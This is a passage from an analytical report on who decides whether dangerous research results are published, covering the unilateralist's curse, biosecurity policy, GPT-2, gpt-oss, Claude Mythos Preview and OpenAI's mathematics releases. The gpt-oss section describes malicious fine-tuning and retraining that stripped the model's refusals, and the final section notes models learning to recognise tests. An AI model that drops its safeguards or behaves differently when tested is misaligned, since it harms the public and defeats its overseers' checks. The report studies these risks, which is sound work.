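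Replacing the internet's encryption takes longer. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know what the weaknesses are, originally planned to take several years to move their own systems to new encryption, and now expect to finish in the first half of 2027. According to CNA, websites obtained hundreds of millions of certificates in November 2026 to prove their identity, and slightly more than half of these contained a P-256 key. If P-256 is vulnerable and others find the attack in four months, many of those sites will probably still be using P-256. A few months' delay helps even less against faked voices, because no fix is coming.

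A laboratory that withholds a method can make a lot of money from a four-month lead while customers have no alternative. The lead's value for safety depends on how the laboratory uses it. MIRI hoped that secrecy would leave more time for alignment research, but withholding a method slows only those who lack it, so safety researchers gain no extra time if the laboratory uses the four months to train its next model.

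## Who should decide whether a result is published

A laboratory can withhold its own result, but it can't stop other teams that have made the same discovery from publishing. The result stays private only while every team holds back, so the team most optimistic about publishing in effect decides for everyone. A conference, a funder or a government could decide instead, but each knows less about the work than the researchers do and has its own interests.

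### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, it will happen more often than it should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

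In their model, each person estimates an action's value with some random error. If the action is harmful, each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. If *N* people make independent errors, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose 20 teams hold a result that should stay private, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all 20 keep it private is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64%. That chance would be 23% with five teams and 92% with 50.

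The highest estimate decides the outcome, and it tends to rise with the number of people estimating, even if none of the teams is selfish or biased towards publishing. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Real teams' errors aren't independent. Researchers who have read the same papers may all make the same mistake, and 20 teams that think exactly alike are no more likely to publish wrongly than one. But the model also leaves out self-interest, and in a field that rewards publication, each team's chance of misjudging a dangerous result may well be above 5%.

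The curse also applies in reverse when anyone can block an action. If a good paper needs approval from four separate bodies, each with a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 19%.

### Remedies and the objection to conformity

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to offset the unilateralist's curse. They suggested three ways to apply the principle.

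The teams could share their evidence and reasoning. But sharing may spread the dangerous result, and people who know the same facts can still disagree.

A team could also require a stronger case for publishing when more teams are able to publish. In one example, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead if they estimate the value of acting to be above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 if two people could act and to 1 if four could, where 1 is the typical size of an error in the estimate. Teams can apply this rule without communicating, but each has to guess how many others have the result.

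Alternatively, each team could defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote, even if it disagrees. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines.

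An outside reviewer can replace a vote and takes less effort to arrange. If each of the 20 teams published only when an independent reviewer agreed, and reviewers also erred 5% of the time, the chance of a wrongful publication would fall from 64% to about 5%. But if teams and reviewers each wrongly rejected 5% of good results, a good result held by only one team would stay unpublished about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

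The main objection is that deference can suppress good work. If most experts share a mistaken belief, a vote among them will confirm it, and they may never see the paper that would have corrected them. Bostrom and colleagues raised the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against their release. They concede that it is unclear whether universal conformity would have improved history, and the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession against the principle.

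Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did harm. They also thought that scholars used to be too deferential, whereas modern science rewards originality, so the unilateralist's curse may be more dangerous now. This is plausible for AI, but it doesn't address the difficulty in Ellsberg's case, where the insiders had reasons to hide what he revealed. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that outsiders could vote too. That would help with a secret about official conduct, but people can't vote on whether to publish a dangerous method without learning something about it.

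### What the curse means for "someone else will publish it"

The curse supports the availability argument less than it first seems to, because teams that act on the argument help make it true. In the example, if one team holds back, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the other 19 will publish anyway. But if all 20 teams publish for that reason, they bring about the outcome they predicted. A binding majority vote would almost always keep the result private, since 11 teams would have to make the same mistake independently.

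Other teams' restraint may also be evidence of danger. Suppose a result is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each team judges correctly 80% of the time. A team that thinks the result is safe should be 80% confident. If it learns that another team judged it dangerous, its confidence should fall to 50%. A second such judgement should lower it to 20%. An online post, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, considers how far people can escape the curse by learning from one another's behaviour.

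Silence is harder to interpret than a stated judgement, since other teams may not have the result or may be keeping it for profit.

### The possible deciders

| Decider | Knowledge | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Know the work in detail, but often little about who might misuse it | Get credit for publishing first | Answer to employers and funders, usually afterwards |
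| Company laboratories | Also know their unreleased models and internal tests | Gain attention from publishing and profit from secrecy | Answer to owners, and to regulators where a law applies |
| Conferences and journals | See the finished paper, and can consult outside experts | Gain prestige from important papers | Answer to their research community |
| Funders | See the plan before there are results | Want their projects to succeed | Answer to governments or donors |
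| Governments | May have intelligence about attackers, but less technical expertise | Want security, and sometimes want to avoid embarrassment | Answer to courts, legislatures and voters, unless secrecy prevents it |

A funder can change or refuse a project before anyone has made a dangerous discovery, whereas conference reviewers usually see a result after the researchers have finished the work and perhaps told colleagues about it. But the funder has to judge an experiment before anyone knows its outcome.

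### Impact statements and ethics review at NeurIPS

In 2020 Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to describe the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. According to *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, the organisers also warned that they might reject papers on ethical grounds regardless of scientific quality.

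Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. Authors effectively opted out in about 10% of papers, for instance by stating that the requirement was "not applicable". This share was highest in theory (25%) and lowest in work on the social aspects of machine learning (1%). Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, although Ashurst and colleagues called this count a crude proxy. Some authors did far more than the conference asked. The longest statement, in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse in detail.

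*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad, 2020) reports a survey of researchers. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary, the vast majority spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, just under half spent less than one hour, and only 16% sought outside help.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorted a sample of 300 statements by theme. Bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%) were among the most common. These are mostly problems with how people build and use a system, so an author could discuss them at length without considering whether publication would help an attacker.

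The statements show that a requirement can make most authors write something about harm. The data cover only papers that the conference accepted and published, so they can't show whether the requirement led anyone to withhold or redact a paper. Ashurst and colleagues thought one year with little guidance was too short to judge the idea, but they found that authors had few incentives to write the statements well.

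In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist, partly because authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist. Authors should consider harmful effects on society, but they don't need to write a separate section. Reviewers can flag a paper for ethics reviewers, who comment on the risks and suggest changes but cannot reject it. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. In May NeurIPS (2026) told prospective ethics reviewers that such rejections were rare, and that authors in past cases had received guidance and an invitation to resubmit.

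Rejecting a paper wouldn't keep its result private. NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint before review, and they can choose to make a rejected paper public on the conference's reviewing site. The NeurIPS code of ethics says authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, but this can conflict with its request that every submission include enough information for others to reproduce the results. A conference can make authors think about harm and can deny them prestige, but to stop publication, someone would have to act earlier, as the Partnership on AI recommended.

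### The hydrogen bomb article and NSDD-189

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants, without access to classified documents. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which covers information about nuclear weapons design even when a private citizen works it out. It argued that the article was dangerous even if many of its facts were public, because Morland had combined them. In March a federal judge accepted that the article contained vital concepts that weren't public and barred its publication while the case continued.

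The government misjudged what was already public. A researcher for the defence found sensitive weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, that described much the same design. The government dropped its suit the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

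The case supports the availability argument up to a point, since two outsiders described the design without official access. But Hansen had been following the case, so his letter wasn't an independent rediscovery. The lawsuit created an attention hazard because it showed the world that Morland was at least roughly right. Bostrom and colleagues use Morland's article as an example of the unilateralist's curse, because every government believed to have the secret had kept it. They thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether publishing the article had been a mistake.

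Outside nuclear weapons research, US policy strongly favours openness for government-funded research. President Reagan set out this policy in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work. It may not otherwise restrict the reporting of unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it.

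The directive NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research, which companies ordinarily keep to themselves. It therefore protects a university's federally funded paper on AI, but it doesn't protect a company's paper or require the company to publish one.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, US officials looked for a less sweeping way than classification to limit the publication of dangerous research. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model of human infection. The US government had helped fund both projects without classifying them. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government,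 urged the teams to publish their conclusions but leave out the details others would need to repeat the work.

The board had no power to enforce this advice, and in March 2012 it reversed itself after reading revised manuscripts. Its members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had made clearer that ferrets that caught his virus through the air didn't die of it. The board also heard that the findings could help people watch for dangerous mutations in nature. Officials had not found a practical way to give the missing details only to the scientists who needed them. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

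The reversal is arguably evidence that expert review works, since the board responded to new information. But the review came very late. Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September 2011, three months before the board gave its first advice. The Dutch government also had a say. It required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to the American journal *Science*, so it could have stopped a paper that the US government was willing to see published.

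In 2012 a US government policy moved the review to an earlier stage. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the policy covered certain research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins, and that officials could classify the research or end its funding after a review.

### Current rules on dual-use biology

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for an end to dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. Under that order, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy in July 2026 to replace the dual-use rules of 2024. The policy bans federal funding for such research when it could have significant negative consequences for society. Funders can support research that only might produce a more harmful agent, but an independent body must first review it. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal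 life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy states that the consequences "could include an information hazard", so reviewers can count the spread of dangerous knowledge as a harm. But it mainly controls which experiments receive money. It says journals "should consider" special review procedures for risky papers but doesn't require them to reject any. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary, adds that the government doesn't intend to impede publication of basic or applied research. Funders may still set conditions on how researchers handle sensitive information, but a condition that stopped a team from reporting unclassified results would be hard to reconcile with NSDD-189 unless a statute allowed it.

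**The new policy restricts computational work much less.** The ban doesn't apply to purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The ban also applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent that a computer helped design. The 2024 policy handled computational work through voluntary guidance. In April 2025, the National Academies' workshop *Navigating the Benefits and Risks of Publishing Studies of In Silico Modeling* (2025) discussed how scientists should publish such work. The new policy sets up a group of officials to monitor AI in biology.

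An American university could therefore train a model that designs more transmissible viruses and publish its weights without breaching the ban, provided it didn't plan to make the viruses and no listed party was involved. Somebody else could then make them, which the policy forbids the university to do with federal money. A broader ban could close this gap, but it might also stop vaccine research that uses similar models. Another option is to control the physical step of making the viruses. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, called in June for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

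British funders ask directly about computational work. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, updated its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* in June 2026. The statement lists AI-driven experimental design without human intervention as an example of such research. It also lists unrestricted access to tools that could enable dangerous work, so a plan to publish a model's weights could itself count as a risk. UKRI promises that declaring a risk won't prejudice a funding decision. This reduces the incentive to hide risks, a problem that the NeurIPS statements never solved.

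### Companies as judges of their own secrecy

Neither policy gives outsiders much say over companies that fund their own research. The American policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. Conference reviewers see only what a company chooses to submit, and companies also have influence at conferences. In Ashurst and colleagues' data, almost 39% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one author from industry.

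The model behind the unilateralist's curse assumes that people want what is best for everyone and make random mistakes. A company's mistakes are likely to favour its own interests. It has reason to publish results that attract customers and investors, and to withhold those that would help a rival or reveal a flaw in its product. A vote among several companies wouldn't correct for this, because they may all want to withhold the same kind of result.

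Outside reviewers can help decide whether to publish if they see the full result and don't profit from the decision. They also need permission to publish their disagreement, since a company could otherwise cite their involvement as approval. Even then, reviewers who depend on the company for future access may hesitate to criticise it. The company may also redact what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

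The conflict of interest matters more for some results than for others. If a company's model finds a recipe for a weapon, the company and the public both have reason to keep it secret, and the company's judgement may be good enough. If a test shows that the company's model deceives its users, the company's interests diverge from the public's, and somebody outside the company should have the final say on what the public learns.

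## How laboratories have decided about language models and their results

OpenAI alone decided whether to release GPT-2 in 2019, because no outside body had a say. Laboratories have since made this decision in much the same way for many of their own models. They have usually expected competitors to catch up within months. OpenAI has treated that expectation as one reason to publish a model, while Anthropic has treated it as a reason to hold one back and give defenders a head start.

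### GPT-2 and its copies

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and published a version with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and phishing. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that few would at first, which would give the field time to discuss the consequences.

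| Date in 2019 | Largest version that anyone could download | Released by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI |
| 20 August | 774 million | OpenAI |
| 22 August | 1.5 billion (a replica) | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the original) | OpenAI |

The availability argument influenced OpenAI's decisions as well as its critics' objections. In May the company listed what it had considered before the second stage, including how easily people could use each size of model, any evidence of misuse, and how likely others were to publish a replica, and how soon.

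Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had trained a model as large as OpenAI's and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, mainly because he wanted to support a norm of caution. His model also turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's despite having the same number of parameters, so his claim to have the same capability was wrong.

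Gokaslan and Cohen succeeded two months later. They estimated that training cost about $50,000, which they covered with free computing from Google. Leahy had also used free computing from Google, so a programme meant to help researchers undermined OpenAI's decision to delay releasing its model. The replica came out 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI published the original 75 days after that, when anyone could already download the copy.

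In November OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people on public forums discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no working tools. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

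The survey is reasonable evidence that the last stage added little to the one before. But OpenAI had published the earlier stage itself, and the argument that a release adds little to what is already available is least convincing when the same laboratory made it available. The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence, since a competent propagandist would have no reason to discuss methods on a public forum.

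OpenAI (2024) later told the US government that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full weights. It did not cite the copies already in circulation as the reason. The events fit OpenAI's explanation, in which the delay tested whether misuse would occur, but they also fit one in which OpenAI ended the delay because the copies had made it ineffective.

Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, examined the staged release of GPT-2 using 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. He found that staged release depended on coordination, because any team with a copy of the model could end it by releasing that copy. People who tried to change how the field shared its work had minor successes, but they met resistance from other researchers and from the field's institutions. Researchers expect one another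 to publish software along with their papers, so AI systems spread with what Shevlane calls a kind of "diplomatic immunity", treated as scientific objects rather than potentially hazardous machines. His interviews help explain why restraint was hard to organise, but he didn't try to establish how dangerous GPT-2 was, so they don't show whether restraint was needed.

In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers instead of releasing it in stages, as it had done with GPT-2. It wanted better control over misuse and revenue to help pay for its research. GPT-3 was also far harder to copy than GPT-2, since it had 175 billion parameters. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which began publishing smaller models of the same kind in March 2021. BLOOM, the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download, appeared in July 2022 and did worse than GPT-3 on many tests. Matching GPT-3's size took about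 two years, compared with six months for GPT-2, probably in large part because of the cost of training.

### Estimating the worst case for gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, noting that the company could not take the weights back once they were out.

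Testing the models as released would have revealed little about that danger, because anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers therefore acted as the attacker, using "malicious fine-tuning", extra training intended to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They trained the larger model to comply with harmful requests. For biology, they then gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

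The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both biology and hacking. The altered model was slightly better at biology than the best open models, which came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, but it didn't substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to publish.

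The comparison with o3 would support publication even if nobody else had published anything, so only the comparison with open models depends on the availability argument. If gpt-oss had reached the "High" level, OpenAI could still have argued that equally dangerous models were already public, but it would have needed that argument much more.

The comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what other open models could already do, because gpt-oss had received the malicious training and most of the others had not. A more serious weakness is that OpenAI tested only the worst case it could produce in 2025, and somebody may later combine the weights with better tools or training methods. The biology tests also measured answers to written problems, which the uplift trials found to be a poor guide to success in a laboratory.

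OpenAI was right to assume the safeguards would not last. Within about a week Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell, had retrained the smaller model to continue any text, and it no longer reliably refused harmful requests. By 2026 Chinese laboratories had published much stronger models, so a capable attacker would have had little reason to choose gpt-oss. Someone may still have misused it in the meantime, because OpenAI can't see what people do with copies on their own computers.

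### "Net new" harm in company frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards those abilities require. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could lead to is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either too sudden to stop or impossible to undo.

OpenAI counts a harm as net new if the same kind of attacker could not already cause it at the same scale and cost using existing tools, such as those available as of 2021, without frontier AI. It also uses 2021 as the baseline for its "High" level of danger in biology, which a model reaches if it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. The baseline is fixed, and ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so a model could reach the "High" level even if it were no more helpful than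 a dozen chatbots already on sale.

Another clause in the framework lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI would therefore measure its model's danger against a fixed 2021 baseline, but could adjust the protection it requires based on what others have released.

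Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, defines a net new outcome in almost the same words but gives no date. Read literally, "existing tools" would include every model released up to the day of the decision, so the baseline would shift as new models are released. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic threat, which is its highest level of risk. It would keep a model from the public if the model gives significant help without enabling the whole attack, and it would consider releasing a model that falls below both levels.

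The lack of a baseline date in Meta's definition could change a decision. Suppose a rival publishes a model that lets a novice make a known pathogen, and Meta then builds another with the same ability. Under OpenAI's definition, the second model would still be highly dangerous, because novices could not do this with the tools of 2021. Under Meta's, a novice making the pathogen would arguably no longer be a net new outcome, and Meta's model would not uniquely enable it. Meta had a strong interest in the looser wording, since it was then publishing the weights of its Llama models.

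Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a clause similar to OpenAI's. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The acknowledgment is valuable because a comparison with the latest rival leaves out the overall risk.

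Under these clauses, one company can relax its safeguards by citing a rival, and the rival can then relax its own by citing the first company. OpenAI limits this for itself by promising to remain more protective than the rival, but Meta's definition has no equivalent limit.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reported that it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks on one set of flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two in several hundred attempts by Anthropic's previous best model.

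Anthropic gave access to the model only to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. It also withheld the details of most of the flaws, because developers had repaired fewer than 1% of them. For some, it published only a hash of its report.

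Anthropic expected models with similar abilities to spread before long, including to developers less committed to safety. Critics of withholding usually rely on this premise, but Anthropic used it to argue for urgency, because a head start is useful only while attackers lack the same tool. The argument depends on defenders being able to use the time. Here they could, because many software flaws can be patched, and the partners were often the companies responsible for writing the patches.

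Some critics thought that attackers could already do what Mythos Preview did. The security company AISLE picked out the relevant code from some of Anthropic's main examples and showed it to eight small or cheap models, and all eight recognised the main flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Anthropic's model had to search entire programs, and it then wrote the attack as well. Recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, so the test shows that small models can do one step of the work. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws, argued partly that a good system around a model matters more than the model. If so, skilled attackers could build such a system too.

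There is better evidence that another leading laboratory could match the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview completed its 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. Weeks later AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in 2 of 10. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards meant to block such uses. The critics were right that Anthropic's lead was short, but the release of GPT-5.5 didn't give criminals a model without safeguards. AISI later estimated that open models lag by four to seven months. If that held in this case, criminals would have had to wait until some time between August and November.

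Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised users had reached it through one of the company's outside contractors. The breach was less damaging than the leak of Meta's LLaMA, because the group could use the model but had no copy of it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The dispute over OpenAI's mathematical results is about how a company should publish discoveries made with a model that nobody else can use. Few people have claimed that the results themselves are dangerous.

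On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI had set its model to work on these problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI also said that the model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but did not say which. After this partial disclosure, mathematicians knew that a model might already have solved the problem they were working on, but they could not find out whether it had or check the proof.

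OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They preferred an independent group and set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. AGMAI can advise companies but can't decide for them. It asked mathematicians how laboratories should release results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that laboratories with significant results release them responsibly. The group would prefer that laboratories stop testing proprietary models on advanced problems altogether, partly because authors have traditionally understood, checked and taken responsibility for their own proofs.

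On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts online, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If each family covers roughly one problem, the model produced publishable results for about 9% of them. OpenAI also published summaries of some of the model's reasoning. It withheld the model, its name and the prompts, although AGMAI had recommended disclosing the name and the prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*.

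The results astonished many mathematicians. One manuscript claimed a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had done this would immediately win a Fields Medal. In TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*, the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt later compared another of OpenAI's results to floodlights coming on in a dark room. He also said the pace was "psychologically taxing for many people", because each batch of results made research that others had under way obsolete.

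The manuscripts themselves impressed people less. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found one so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Other readers found explanations that made no sense and results that had already been proved. Only about 300 results came with a proof that a computer could check. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had such a proof. The errors support checking manuscripts before release, but readers found them quickly because the manuscripts were public.

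Withholding the results might not have kept them from others for long. Mowshowitz quotes a user who said that his agents, running on models anyone could buy, had already solved some of the same problems. According to Mills, by late November an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. When results are harmless and others can soon obtain them too, a company has little reason to withhold them and a strong reason to publish quickly, since the credit goes to whoever publishes first.

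The hurry may also have made other people more secretive. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, and Levent Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. Buckmaster also said that some mathematicians now feared their use of AI tools had contributed to OpenAI's results. They might talk less openly about unfinished work, in which case a large publication would have made the rest of the field less open.

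### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It published the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. The third was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, rests on consistent foundations. OpenAI gave this 1,147-page proof only to five physicists.

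The stated reason for the delay was accuracy. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes OpenAI as saying that its model produced the proof on 9 September, and that the company postponed release because the work was so long and complex. OpenAI waited for a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and finished it on 16 October. The physicists then wanted to check the proof themselves. AGMAI called for its immediate release. On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code, but not the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* noted that nobody had explained the omission.

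Douglas, Gross and colleagues released everything on 25 November and explained the delay in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). They argued that a computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but not that it proves the theorem the company announced. OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the physicists had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on. They concluded that a short, fixed delay is worthwhile because readers then get the material along with an account of what it does and doesn't establish.

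The Navier–Stokes proof supports the case for committee review before release, up to a point. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues, who found that OpenAI's Lean code for the proof didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code reflected a valid but different solution. A committee might have caught the mismatch before release. But Hansen's team, which no committee had chosen for the task, could catch it because OpenAI had published both the code and the paper.

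The most damaging objection in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* is that OpenAI publicised its claim a month before anyone outside the committee could challenge it. OpenAI had described part of the material as "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of fundamental particles. Once the manuscript was public, the post objected that the construction has no Higgs field, which is essential to the Standard Model. Fair or not, specialists could have made that criticism in October if they had seen the proof. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by delaying its announcement until the material was ready.

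Secrecy gave no protection in this case, and nobody claimed it did. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman had been publicly posting their own work on Yang–Mills theory. They also said they had a proof of existence in four dimensions, which filled tens of thousands of unchecked pages. OpenAI's proof extended techniques that the physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that with "ten Balabans" people would have finished the work by the 1990s.

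Douglas and colleagues conceded that the group that applies a policy of delay should not also set it, a point that holds well beyond physics. They called for physicists to agree on a policy through open discussion, preferably under a professional society, and said they would publish whatever OpenAI sent them until then, marked as unassessed. Altman said on a podcast that "we should not be sitting on a major fundamental science discovery". When asked whether OpenAI had more unpublished breakthroughs, he said that of course it did.

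OpenAI does seem to treat dangerous mathematics differently, since it withheld the methods behind its cryptographic findings in December.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well the company's models had predicted text since GPT-3.5. Laboratories usually keep such figures as trade secrets. The ones OpenAI published could help its competitors, but they were of no use to a criminal.

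Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if 10 tokens were equally likely. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki associates each of these small drops with new abilities. After an upgrade brought the score to about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1, the model began solving long-standing problems in mathematics one after another.

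Pachocki puts shared safety measures ahead of concerns about helping competitors. He argues that important abilities appear as perplexity falls, and that nobody can predict which ones. He also thinks AI could bring a great many new training methods as soon as 2027, while the methods for checking a model's behaviour are likely to get worse as models learn to recognise tests. He therefore wants laboratories to agree on a limit that none will cross until monitoring reaches a specific milestone. To do that they need a common measure, which they can't judge until somebody publishes numbers. He had already written in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

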